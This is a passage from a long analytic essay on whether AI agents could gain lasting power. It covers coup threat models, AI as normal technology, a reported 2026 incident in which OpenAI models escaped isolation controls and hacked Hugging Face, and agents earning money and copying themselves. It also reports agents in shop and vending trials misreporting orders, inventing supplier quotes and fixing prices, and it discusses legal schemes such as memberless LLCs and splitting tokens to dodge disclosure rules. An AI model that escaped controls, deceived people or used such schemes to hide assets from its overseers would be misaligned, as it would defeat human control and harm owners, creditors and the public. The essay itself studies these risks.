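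The commenter also noted that if AIs took over a country and then handed it to the person who had asked for the takeover, this would suggest that alignment was working. This would be weak evidence, because a misaligned AI that still needed the leader's name, money or legal authority would also hand over power and wait until it no longer needed them. The leader could test its obedience with small orders, but the most important test would be an order to give up control, which he would have little reason to give.

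This objection applies only if the AI is misaligned. A perfectly loyal AI would not outmanoeuvre its ruler, but it could outlive him. Davidson and colleagues themselves warn that coup leaders could use AI to preserve and pursue their goals far into the future. Their argument therefore shows that a human could take power, but not that a human would still hold it 100 years later.

### AI as a normal technology

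Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think humans will remain in control of AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades and through the choices of people and organisations.

Electricity took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity statistics after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until they redesigned their factories around production lines and trained workers differently. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to follow a similar course, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They cite a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of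 cases in hospitals. The tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish an AI's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change the world around it. An AI that could run a bank perfectly has no power over the bank until someone gives it access. Many safety researchers assume that very capable AIs will gain power and therefore try to give them good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop AIs from gaining dangerous power.

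A hospital that uses an AI to order medicines could give it access to the pharmacy budget but not the payroll, block unusually large orders automatically, and let staff cancel any order within a day. Auditors could check a sample each month. None of these controls requires the AI to have good intentions. By contrast, Narayanan and Kapoor have little faith in making a person approve every decision. They say that person either starts approving decisions without checking them or slows the hospital so much that a less careful rival does better.

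Proponents of this view expect competition to favour well-controlled AI, because customers will avoid systems that make too many errors. Their best example is self-driving cars. Cruise, which expanded aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind the more cautious Waymo. But a car crash is easy to notice and a regulator can trace it to a company, whereas a ministry can slowly stop checking its AI's advice without any such obvious event. Competition is therefore better at preventing accidents than a gradual loss of control.

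*AI as Normal Technology* also leaves out military AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor say needs a separate and deeper analysis, so it doesn't address the possibility of a president with a robot army. On civilian AI, their advice overlaps with that of Davidson and colleagues, since both worry about concentrated power and want to spread control widely.

### Their answer to the events of 2026

The journalist Derek Thompson accepted Kapoor and Narayanan's account of slow economic change but thought AI's dangers might justify extraordinary government action, such as stopping companies from releasing some models. In their May 2026 reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, also published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they conceded that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. A criminal can use a new model against a hospital on the day the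 model is released, even though the hospital may need years to change its own procedures.

Kapoor and Narayanan's solution is resilience, the ability to withstand an attack and recover. They think that even if the best models were restricted, similar ones would become widely available within a few months. They want governments to use those months to help schools, hospitals and power companies find and repair weaknesses. For years, software has found security flaws on a scale no human could match, and it became a standard tool for defenders because they could get it too. But Kapoor and Narayanan admit that resilience requires many public bodies to work together, which the American government is not known for doing well.

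The attack on Hugging Face came two months later. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI wrote that its models had evaded controls designed to isolate them from the internet and had acted against the goals of their assigned tasks. Dan Shipper, chief executive of the media company Every, thought the talk of rogue agents overlooked the part people had played. In Every's *Agents Find a Way* (2026), he noted that people had trained the model to be unusually persistent, removed its safeguards against hacking and asked it to carry out an exploit.

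Shipper's explanation shows that humans created the conditions for the attack, but OpenAI didn't ask its models to break into another company. People can be responsible for something they don't control, just as the owner of an out-of-control dog is responsible when it bites a neighbour.

The incident only partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, relying substantially on its own AI-based defences. This is the kind of resilience Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. But OpenAI's controls had already failed, and in exercises it ran in 2025, the institute had found that monitoring and response lagged well behind what the models could do. Platformer, a technology newsletter, adds that OpenAI was under no obligation to publish so much detail about the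 attack. Outsiders can hardly help control an AI if they learn of its failures only when its owner chooses to disclose them.

In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". That is difficult to reconcile with what happened at OpenAI, one of the companies best placed to control AI. *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor's selection of their most important essays up to August 2026, contains no title about the attack.

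An August essay reports early evidence, from two case studies, that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. This matters because the 2025 guide acknowledges that its thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. The guide still expresses doubt that self-improvement would be decisive, because many of the limits on an AI come from the people and institutions that decide what it may do.

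### How small steps become hard to reverse

Those people and institutions can also remove the limits themselves. Suppose an insurer has 100 claims assessors and replaces ten of them with AI each year. After the first year, it could reverse the decision by hiring ten people. After ten years, it would need to hire 100, and it might have nobody left who remembers how to handle a difficult claim without the AI. Even though the change was gradual and each step was reversible, the company could no longer easily go back.

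The history of electricity supports this objection. Factory owners took decades to switch to electric motors, but once they had rebuilt their factories around them, they could not simply return to steam. Slow adoption gives people time to notice a problem, but also to become dependent. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise that people will be tempted to let AI do larger tasks from start to finish, which would make it harder to understand and control, but they think the added risk will naturally limit this. That seems right if the decision-maker bears the risk, but less so if the public or the creditors of a limited liability company do.

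Their strongest reply is that depending on a technology does not make it an actor. Cities depend completely on electricity, and nobody thinks the power grid rules them. An AI that manages claims for an insurer is similar as long as it does what the insurer wants. The comparison fails if the AI can pursue an aim the insurer has rejected and the insurer depends on it too much to switch it off.

### The test of the missing principal

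This view differs in practice from the others when the human behind an AI dies, objects or loses their position. Humans are still the actors if another human can then take over the assets and change the AI's aims, but if the AI keeps the assets and its aims, it has become an actor itself, regardless of its legal status.

Suppose a woman owns a company worth 10 million dollars that is run by an AI, and she has told the AI to buy farmland. She dies, and her children inherit the company and want to sell the land. If the AI sells it, the AI was her tool and is now theirs. If it instead moves the remaining money into wallets the children cannot open and keeps buying farmland through other companies, the children legally own the money but the AI controls it.

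She might instead change her mind while she is alive. If the AI obeyed her only as long as she wanted farmland, she never really controlled it. But no one could have known that from its earlier behaviour, because while an owner and an AI agree, there is little evidence of which of them would win a dispute.

A court might find that the person directing an AI committed fraud and replace her. If the AI secretly keeps taking her orders, it has defied the court, but a human is still in charge. Davidson and colleagues describe this danger, and the remedy is to find and stop her. If the AI obeys neither her nor the court, arresting her won't stop it, and the authorities have to target its money and computers.

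The hardest case is an AI that faithfully follows someone who has died. A dictator's robot army might enforce his wishes for centuries. If nobody alive could change the army's orders, its neighbours would have to deal with the AI, so for practical purposes the AI would be the ruler. One could say that the dictator still rules, much as the framers of an old constitution do, but living people can amend a constitution, and common-law courts have long limited how far into the future a dead owner can tie up property.

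Owners could rehearse some of these situations. A company might hand control to a deputy for a month and reverse some of the AI's main decisions. The owners would learn something important if the AI resisted, but less if it cooperated, because an AI that recognised the exercise could wait for it to end.

A modest program already meets part of the test. If the creator of an Automaton died, the program could keep following its founding instruction until its host switched it off or it had spent its 500 dollars and any more it managed to earn.

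## Whether an AI agent can earn its own upkeep and grow

An Automaton that starts with 500 dollars can keep running only if it earns at least as much as it spends. If it does, it is a self-sustaining agent, an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own computing and continues without human support. A self-sovereign agent, as Qu and colleagues define it, must also be able to move or copy itself and to change its methods when conditions change.

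### What an agent must earn

Qu and colleagues set out a break-even condition. Over any period, an agent can pay its own way if

expected revenue ≥ model use + outside tools + servers and storage + transaction fees + failed attempts

An AI agent can already hold cryptocurrency, pay for model use through services such as OpenRouter, and copy itself onto a rented server, but it lacks a steady income. Qu and colleagues cite the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test based on freelance projects such as 3D animation and architectural design, in which even leading agents succeeded only about 2.5% of the time. At that rate, an agent would attempt about 40 projects for each one that earned a fee, so a 100-dollar job would be worthwhile only if each attempt cost less than 2.50 dollars. Newer models probably do better, but the fee from each success would still have to cover the cost of failed attempts.

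Qu and colleagues point out that an agent could support itself with one narrow trade, or work only when prices were favourable. They mention a LinkedIn post by Luis Benavides, who reported that his agent had published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about 200 dollars in a week. They also mention a model whose maker reports a running cost of about one dollar an hour. An agent with those earnings and that running cost would spend 168 dollars on computing if it ran all week, leaving 32 dollars for everything else. That margin is thin and depends on a builder's own account of a single week. A platform that objected to 2,000 machine-written posts could also end the business by closing the account.

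### Shops run by AI

In the first half of 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents, had the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and answered customers' messages. When a customer offered it 100 dollars for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost 15 dollars online, it replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and let customers talk it into discounts. The shop lost money, even though Andon Labs' employees restocked the fridge and acted as its wholesaler.

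Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop did better after the company switched to newer models and gave Claudius better tools. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, and it had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared as the business expanded to New York and London. A second AI, which Anthropic appointed as chief executive, probably helped less. It approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused.

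Anthropic did not publish a profit total or mention the cost of running the models. A person also had to approve every purchase, and people delivered the goods, stacked the shelves and rescued the agents from bad deals. The agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee told them that a 1958 American law banned such contracts. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), the company could charge its vending agents for help with ordering and physical tasks, so the agents' accounts may have included the cost of some of this labour.

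These omissions could easily turn a profit into a loss. Suppose a machine takes in 1,000 dollars a week from goods that cost 600 dollars, leaving 400 dollars before computing and labour. If the model costs 150 dollars a week to run and helpers work 15 hours at 20 dollars an hour, the business loses 50 dollars a week.

Andon Labs' founder Lukas Petersson nevertheless said he didn't think humans could do much better with the original machine (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). But its customers worked in the same building, and most of them wanted the experiment to continue or at least enjoyed it. Wall Street Journal reporters, by contrast, persuaded another of these agents to give away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

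Luna's shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, is a harder test because it must pay rent and wages. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at 7,500 dollars a month and gave Luna, which runs on Claude, 100,000 dollars and a corporate credit card. The shop soon lost about 13,000 dollars, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which summarises a Bloomberg report. Luna calculated that the shop needed to earn about 500 dollars a day to break even. If this means sales, it is too low, because rent alone is 250 dollars a day and the other 250 would have to cover goods, staff and computing.

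Later reports give different figures for the loss. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* says the shop was down 62,000 dollars after about four months. In September, an SFGate reporter quoted by Slashdot wrote that Luna had 60,000 dollars left, which would mean a loss of 40,000. One figure may be the balance misreported as the loss, or the two reports may count different costs. The reporter also found that revenue was far below the cost of tokens, the small units of text by which AI companies charge for their models. If so, the shop would have lost money even without paying for rent, stock or staff.

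Andon Labs legally employs the staff and handles problems such as pay for cancelled shifts. Luna approved every request for time off, including some that left nobody to open the shop. "It's almost like I'm running the store," one clerk told IEEE Spectrum. The founders told Observer that they wanted to find out what an AI manager could do, not to maximise retail profits. A more commercial owner might have chosen a cheaper site or given up sooner, so the losses are better evidence of how much help an AI still needs than of the best result it could achieve.

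The company's café in Stockholm has similar problems. Its manager, Mona, an agent that runs on Google's Gemini, arranged electricity, permits and suppliers. It also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the café took in 5,700 dollars in roughly its first month and spent more than 16,000 dollars of its 21,000-dollar budget. Andon Labs hoped that much of this spending was start-up costs. Six months later, the café was still unprofitable. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that it made fewer than ten sales on most days and that Mona's token costs often equalled or exceeded the day's revenue.

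A café has to pay for its computing whether or not anyone comes in, so more customers would help. But high demand caused problems in another trial Lichtenberg describes, in which about 25 Fortune journalists asked an Andon Labs agent to buy supplies for a conference. With dozens of requests arriving at once, the agent lost track of several orders, recorded some items as bought when they weren't, and ordered everything the night before. An agent with this weakness can't grow just by accepting more work.

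### Profit in simulations

Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench 2, in which a model manages a simulated vending machine for a simulated year. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains that the score is the agent's final bank balance, averaged over five runs. The agent has to deal with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would earn about $63,000.

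*AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, August 2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 had an average balance of $11,182, the highest of three models that ran competing machines. That is about 18% of the estimate for a human, though competition may have lowered all three models' prices.

This balance might leave little profit after computing costs. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, each agent starts with 500 dollars and writes 60 to 100 million tokens over the year, and its instructions mention a charge of 100 dollars per million tokens. At that rate, the computing would cost 6,000 to 10,000 dollars. If that charge was already deducted from the final balance, Opus 5 made a profit of more than 10,000 dollars. If it wasn't, the profit was about 700 to 4,700 dollars.

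Opus 5 also used methods that might not work for long in a real market. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that it invented rival quotes to bargain with suppliers, joined schemes to coordinate prices and broke 11 truces with its competitors. It paid customers just $8.54. A simulation overstates what dishonesty would earn if it leaves out the consequences a real business could face, such as suppliers refusing to deal with it, customers reversing their card payments and a prosecutor investigating the price-fixing.

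*AI Agent Economics* (Zhang and Shang, 2026) describes a closer test of survival, using 24 simulated worlds, each with six agents based on GPT or DeepSeek models. Each agent started with 38 units of energy and used 3 units a day for upkeep, plus 0.08 units each time it called its model. It could earn energy only by solving cybersecurity puzzles, and it dropped out if it ran out of energy. Each day offered three puzzles, worth 14, 22 and 34 units.

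In the 12 main worlds, the agents solved 62 puzzles and earned 944 units. They made 18,349 model calls over a total of 791 days of agent life, which works out to about 3,840 units in charges. They earned only about a quarter of their upkeep and lived mostly on their starting energy. At this rate, six agents would use about 29 units a day, so solving the hardest puzzle every day would have supported all of them. Zhang and Shang chose the charges and rewards, and a real market could be more or less favorable.

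The agents also helped one another by transferring energy. Of the 86 transfers in these worlds, 34 went to agents about to run out, and 30 of those kept the recipient alive for another day. But the transfers added no energy overall, and the group still ran down its reserves. In four further worlds, Zhang and Shang let agents continue even without energy. Those agents made only one transfer, compared with 41 in the matching worlds, though they still competed for access to the puzzles. This suggests that payment between agents depends on whether money buys something they need, but six copies in a small world are limited evidence about a real economy.

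| Trial | Result | Computing cost | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, early 2025 | Real loss | Not published | Restocking and supply |
| Project Vend, later phase | Few loss-making weeks | Not published | Approval of purchases, deliveries, rescue from bad deals |
| Andon Market | Real loss of $40,000 or $62,000 | Far above revenue | Shop staff and Andon Labs |
| Stockholm café | Still unprofitable in November 2026 | Often at least equal to the day's revenue | Baristas and Andon Labs |
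| Vending-Bench 2 | Simulated balance of $11,182 | About $6,000 to $10,000, possibly already deducted | None in the simulated business |
| *AI Agent Economics* | Simulated income of a quarter of upkeep | Included | None during the simulation |

### Truth Terminal and Manfred

Qu and colleagues describe Truth Terminal, which Andy Ayrey built, as an early agent that managed its own X account and wallet. The wallet held more than 1 million dollars, but that wealth came from a token that someone else created.

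A rising token price also differs from income. Suppose a wallet holds tokens quoted at 1 million dollars, but buyers want only 100,000 dollars' worth at that price. The agent would have to accept less for the rest, and its own sales might scare off buyers. Qu and colleagues note that most agents of this kind depend on issuing such tokens, so a change in one platform's rules could end their income.

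Anyone can check the balance of a public wallet, but the agent's independence is much harder to verify. A blockchain records the use of the right key, but not whether a program or a person used it. If Ayrey can sign with the key or replace the program, he controls the money in practice. An outside auditor would have to establish that he can do neither, perhaps by inspecting a sealed processor like the one that held tee_hee_he's key.

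Manfred is another case in which a person backs the agent. In May 2026, its promoters claimed that it had formed its own company in Ohio. According to Rentier Digital, a personal blog, Justice Conder signed as the company's legal guarantor and would be liable for its broken contracts and wrongful acts. If so, creditors could pursue Conder even if Manfred handled the paperwork.

Filing the paperwork to form a company doesn't require much independence. *Form Your LLC in Claude*, published by the business banking company Meow, describes how Claude registered a Delaware company and applied for a tax number. The human founder supplied a social security number, a driving licence and a selfie for the identity check. Meow's *Business Banking Account for an LLC* says that American banks must identify anyone who owns or controls at least 25% of a company that opens an account.

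A public register could confirm that Manfred's company exists, but not that the agent decided to form it or that only the agent can spend the company's money. Checking those claims would require the bank's list of authorised users, the company's ownership agreement and the records of who gave the agent its instructions. The best test would be whether Manfred could in practice refuse if Conder told it to close the company.

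### How agents pay one another

An agent that buys a single answer from another agent might owe only a tenth of a cent. Xu points out that card companies typically charge a minimum of about 30 cents per payment, or 300 times what the agent owes. Some blockchain networks can process such small payments cheaply, and agents can also combine many purchases into one payment.

The payment system x402 uses the web status code for "payment required". A server replies to an agent's request with a price, the agent signs a payment from its wallet, and the server provides the data or service. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, focuses on proving that a purchase was authorised. Both can let software pay without a person approving each purchase, but neither gives the software a reason to buy or something useful to sell.

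Trust is harder to automate. Xu suggests that a buyer could lock its payment in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that releases the money when the seller proves it has done the work. This is practical for some calculations, because a program can check the answer, but much less so for a logo or a legal opinion, where the buyer and seller may disagree about quality and no program can settle the dispute.

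The number of payments can be a misleading measure of this economy. If two agents passed the same dollar between them 1,000 times a day, they would produce 1,000 dollars of daily volume and no income. A better measure would count only payments between agents with different owners, for services that the buyer used. In the shop trials, nearly all the revenue presumably came from people. An economy of agents that paid one another would need money from outside to cover its electricity and chips, unless some of the agents owned power stations and chip factories.

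### Whether agents can copy themselves

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, divides replication into smaller tasks, such as obtaining computing power and copying a model onto it. It found that models' success rate on these tasks rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. The institute cautions that success in simplified tests doesn't mean a model could copy itself and survive in real conditions.

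An agent must complete every step of replication to succeed. If replication required five steps and an agent had an independent 60% chance of completing each one, it would complete all five only about 8% of the time. But if it could try 20 times without anyone noticing, its chance of succeeding at least once would be about 80%. Security teams therefore need to notice failed attempts as well as successful ones.

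A copy then has to pay for itself. Suppose it earns 60 dollars a day, costs 40 dollars to run and needs 400 dollars to make another copy. It saves 20 dollars a day and can duplicate itself after 20 days. If every copy does the same, the population doubles every 20 days, and one copy becomes 1,024 in 200 days. If the copies pooled their savings, a large population could double in about 14 days, because it could buy a new copy whenever it had saved 400 dollars in total.

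If each copy earns only 35 dollars a day, it loses 5 dollars a day. A copy with 400 dollars in savings would last 80 days, and the population would then shrink. The agent's abilities might be the same in both cases, and the difference is whether someone will pay enough for its work.

Growth would push down the price the copies could charge. After 200 days, the 1,024 copies would need customers who together spend more than 61,000 dollars a day. If they all offered the same service, they would compete with one another, and growth would stop once their earnings fell by a third. Other people could also rent the same model and offer the service for slightly less. Cheap copying lets the population grow, but the competition it allows would tend to remove the profit that pays for that growth. Cheaper computing might not solve this, because competitors would get it too.

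Hosts could also remove copies before the copies had saved enough to duplicate. If hosts removed about 3.4% of the copies each day, half would disappear within 20 days, and the rest would only replace them by duplicating. A host might remove many copies at once, because identical agents are likely to leave similar traces and make similar mistakes.

An agent that broke the law could escape some of these limits. If it stole computing power, it would save most of the 40 dollars a day, and even 35 dollars in earnings would be profitable. Qu and colleagues warn that agents seeking steady revenue may find that fraud or other illicit work pays better than honest trade. Agents could also hire people through online platforms for physical tasks. But breaking the law would give victims and police a stronger reason to look for them, and hosts a stronger reason to remove them.

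### How long it would take to become rich

Investment could allow an AI to grow without finding new customers for every copy. Suppose that AIs hold 1 billion dollars of capital in a world with 500 trillion dollars of wealth. Their share is 0.0002%, so it must grow 5,000-fold to reach 1%. If the world's wealth grows by 5% a year and the AIs' capital grows at an annual rate of g, the number of years is

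ln(5,000) ÷ ln((1 + g) ÷ 1.05)

where ln is the natural logarithm. At 30% growth, the AIs reach 1% in about 40 years. At 100%, they need about 13 years. At 10%, they need 183 years, and at 5%, their share never changes.

The result depends heavily on keeping up the same growth rate. An investor with 1 billion dollars can put it into a few unusually good opportunities, but there may not be enough of them for an investor with trillions. In the 100% case, the AIs would hold about 9 trillion dollars by the end, and would have to gain nearly 5 trillion of it in the last year. Their purchases would raise the price of whatever they bought.

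Taxes and payments to human owners would also slow them down. If governments took half of a 30% annual gain, the AIs would need about 94 years. Rapid growth elsewhere would have a similar effect. If AI made the world's wealth grow by 25% a year, capital growing at 30% would need more than 200 years to reach 1%. The AIs' share would rise slowly in such a world, but people might still not be safe from powerful AIs.

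The total also matters less if the AIs don't act together. A thousand agents with $1 million each might compete for the same investments and oppose one another's political aims. They would resemble a single rich investor only if they shared goals or had a reliable way to coordinate.

The starting billion is currently the least realistic part of the example. A wallet of 1 million dollars would take 26 years to reach 1 billion at 30% growth a year, or 10 years at 100%. People could greatly shorten this by giving an agent money, buying its tokens or investing in a company it ran. A wealthy person could remove the wait altogether by leaving 1 billion dollars under an AI's control, if the law or the AI's practical control over the assets allowed it to keep them.

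## Whether the law already lets an AI hold property

American law treats an AI program as property, so it cannot inherit, and a person who wants to leave money to an AI cannot simply name it in a will. LoPucki (*Algorithmic Entities*, 2018) explains that even an intelligent algorithm can neither own property nor legally bind people to carry out its decisions. Nobody can sue a robot either, according to Michalski (*How to Sue a Robot*, 2018). Saudi Arabia gave "citizenship" to a robot called Sophia in 2017, but Chesterman regards this as a publicity stunt.

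The law does give legal status to some other nonhuman things. Someone who wanted an AI to hold property could ask a legislature to copy one of these arrangements for AI, or try to put the AI inside an existing one.

### Legal persons that are not human

| | Who speaks for it | What it can own | Why the law gives it this status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporation | Directors and officers | Almost any property | A business can outlast its founders, and investors can limit their risk |
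| Ship | Its owner, if the owner comes to court | Nothing | Victims have something to sue when the owner is abroad or hidden |
| Hindu deity | A human manager, or someone a court appoints | Land, money and other gifts | Gifts for worship stay with the deity |
| Whanganui River | Two guardians, one nominated by Māori and one by the Crown | Parts of the riverbed and a fund | The status settled a long Māori claim and recognised the river as an ancestor |

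The ship has the weakest status of the four. A victim can have it arrested in port and, if nobody pays, a court can sell it. In 1868, the US Supreme Court held the steamship China liable for a collision caused by a pilot whom New York law had required it to take on board, even though its owners had done nothing wrong. But a ship cannot own cargo or sign a contract, and LoPucki does not count ships as legal entities.

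The deity can own a great deal of property. In *Pramatha Nath Mullick v Pradyumna Kumar Mullick* (1925), members of a Calcutta family took turns worshipping an idol, and one wanted to move it to his house for his turn. The Privy Council, then the final court of appeal for British India, held that the idol was a legal person that could sue and be sued. Its manager had powers like those of someone who looks after a child's inheritance. Because the family members had their own interests in the dispute, the judges wanted a disinterested person to represent the idol.

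New Zealand's parliament made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, after more than a century of Māori campaigning. The law did not require anyone to believe the river was conscious. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes the river's personhood as a practical way to govern a place where two legal traditions meet.

In every case, a human signs the documents, hires the lawyers and decides whether to settle. A legislature could give an AI property on the same terms, with a human guardian who managed the money for it, but the AI would then have no control over what it owned. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has proposed the reverse, in which the AI would own nothing but would control everything a company owned.

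### A company with no members

In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (Bayern, 2014), he argued that Bitcoin already let software do business without a bank or a human account holder, and that a company with no members would suit such software. An LLC, or limited liability company, is a flexible American type of company whose owners are its members. A private contract called the operating agreement sets most of its rules. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, gives four steps:

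1. A founder registers an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the company must do whatever a particular program decides.
3. The founder transfers the program and any computers it needs to the company.
4. The founder resigns, which leaves the company with no members.

The company can now buy a house, hire a plumber or sue a tenant. The program chooses what the company does, and no human has the authority within the company to overrule it. Bayern suggests that the program could be as simple as a broker of cloud storage, provided that a court could tell what it had decided. The company would also need a lawyer, since a company that ignores a lawsuit can lose by default, but the founder could hire one in advance.

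Most lawyers would probably agree that a robot cannot buy land. Bayern accepts this and claims only that the company gives software a close substitute for legal personhood. The company would remain subject to ordinary law, so regulators could fine it and creditors could sue it.

### Whether the company would survive

*Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (Scherer, 2018) disputes the fourth step. One argument is that New York law defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons", so a company that loses its last member would no longer fit the definition. Bayern replies that the definition applies unless the context requires otherwise, and that the same statute allows a company to continue for a time without members. Virginia lets people form an LLC before it has any members and sets no default deadline for adding one.

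Scherer also noticed that the New York statute refers to a manager as "him or her", which he took as a sign that legislators expected humans to be in charge. This is weak evidence, because companies have managed other companies in New York for decades.

The rules on dissolution are a more serious obstacle. Under the uniform act on which many states have based their LLC laws, a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern argues that this is only a default rule, which the operating agreement can replace. The act lists the rules that founders cannot change, and the 90-day limit is not among them. Even if a court disagreed, the company would enter a period of winding up, which can last for years and during which it could still own property and go to court.

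Bayern's argument is persuasive about the statute's text but less so about its purpose. Lawyers use memberless companies mainly as "shelf" companies, which they register in advance and keep until a client needs one. A judge could accept that the statute allows a gap between members and still refuse to let it last forever. LoPucki, who takes the danger of such companies very seriously, also finds Bayern's reading questionable.

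Scherer objects more broadly that judges would find the result absurd. Bayern answers that the question would reach them only after the company had done a lot of business. Suppose the company buys a house for 350,000 dollars, and eight months later, when the house is worth 390,000, the neighbours discover that a robot controls the company. Bayern asks what a judge could fairly do. Returning the house to the seller, who already has the 350,000 dollars, would make no sense, and it is not clear that the neighbours have suffered any wrong they could sue over.

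However, a court could let the original sale stand and appoint someone to sell the house, pay the company's debts and close the company. The seller would keep the 350,000 dollars and the new buyer would get a valid title. Bayern is probably right that the neighbours could not bring this case, but he accepts that the state might.

Another version of the plan avoids the argument about members. A founder creates two companies, makes each a member of the other, and then resigns from both. Each company then has one member, as the statute requires, and neither has a human member. LoPucki accepts that this would work. Delaware's draft bill would close this loophole, but only for its new type of company.

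A founder could also keep human members but make them powerless. Bayern imagines 1,000 strangers who each receive a small payment to join. Any change to the company requires 990 votes, and the founder pays 20 members to promise always to vote no. Only 980 votes remain, so the members cannot take away the program's authority unless at least 10 of the 20 break their promise. Courts can dissolve a company whose members are deadlocked, but they rarely do if the business still works.

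These plans need to succeed in only one state, because American courts generally judge a company's internal affairs under the law of the state where it is registered, even if it does all its business elsewhere. Bayern (2019), a post on an Oxford law blog, concludes from this that only a fundamental overhaul of business law could prevent such companies. That seems too strong, because Congress could require every American company to have a human director. The law would be short, though it would be a large change politically. Some founders would evade it by naming a false director, but they would be committing fraud.

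### Whether registration helps the police or the AI

LoPucki worries mainly about what an AI could do with a company. He calls a company an "algorithmic entity" if an algorithm makes its decisions without human participation. Such a company could hire people to open bank accounts, meet customers and appear in court, so outsiders might never learn that no human was in charge. He thinks these companies would have their greatest advantage over human rivals in crime, because police cannot arrest a program and the threat of death does not deter it. One of his examples is a company that matches hired killers with customers and hides its fees behind layers of other companies.

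Someone would have to set up the first one without keeping any ownership or control. LoPucki suggests several motives. A terrorist might want a source of funds that would survive his arrest, and a businessman might want a company that harassed his competitors. A philanthropist might trust a program to follow her instructions more faithfully than a charity would. The cost would depend on the business. A computer costing a few hundred dollars might run a chain of vending machines. In 2018 LoPucki estimated $500,000 to $1 million for the hardware to run a program like IBM's Watson, which had beaten human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*.

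LoPucki blames governments for making this easy. States and small countries compete for registration fees by asking few questions, and a company can avoid new rules by moving its registration elsewhere. When he wrote, most American states did not ask who owned a new company, so they could not have told the police. In 2021 Congress passed a law requiring companies to report their real owners to the Treasury, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

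In *Artificial Intelligence and Interspecific Law* (Science, 2023), Daniel Gervais and John Nay drew the opposite lesson. They argued that a legal entity would give courts a target, an argument Nay later used for Delaware's draft. They would also train AIs to follow the law, including its spirit where the wording is unclear, and use other AIs to monitor them. According to Vanderbilt Law School's *With AI-Managed Corporations on the Horizon*, they doubt that anyone will stop AI development, given how much money is at stake.

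The disagreement depends largely on what a state learns when it registers a company. If the register contains a verified human, the AI's location and a list of its assets, police have enough to start an investigation. If it contains only a name and the address of an agent who represents thousands of companies, the AI can own buildings while police learn very little. American registers in 2018 were much closer to the second description, which supports LoPucki's position. His argument that a company would give an AI an advantage in crime is weaker, because an AI could sell stolen data for cryptocurrency without one.

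### Laws for organisations run by code

Several places have passed laws for decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs. A DAO is a group whose members usually vote with cryptocurrency tokens and whose rules run as smart contracts on a blockchain. Unless a DAO has a registered company, its members risk being personally liable for its debts, as partners in a firm would be. Legislators passed these laws to protect members from that liability, not to free the software from members' control.

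Vermont acted first, in 2018, by letting an LLC choose to become a "blockchain-based" company and run all or part of its governance on a blockchain. The company's operating agreement must explain how people become members and what happens after a security breach. In 2021, Wyoming created a special kind of LLC for DAOs. Smart contracts can help manage it, but only if someone can update them. A Wyoming DAO must dissolve if it takes no action for a year, which applies to abandoned projects but not to a program that trades every day.

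The Marshall Islands, a Pacific country that registers many foreign ships and companies, passed its own DAO law in 2022. Members with small holdings can be anonymous, but the organisation must identify anyone who holds at least 25% of the voting rights.

None of these laws expressly provides for an AI with no human behind it. All three are written for organisations whose members are legal persons. But companies are legal persons too, so Bayern's pair of companies that own each other might fit the wording of the Vermont or Wyoming law.

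An AI could also gain control in practice without legally becoming a member. Suppose a DAO has 1,000 voting tokens and an AI buys 501 of them. The smart contract counts votes from wallets and cannot check whether a human owns them, so the AI wins every vote. In the Marshall Islands, the AI would have to be identified as a large holder, but it could evade that rule by splitting the tokens among three wallets, each holding 167 (16.7%). This would be unlawful, but the AI would control the organisation until somebody noticed.

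### Keys, title and what a court can seize

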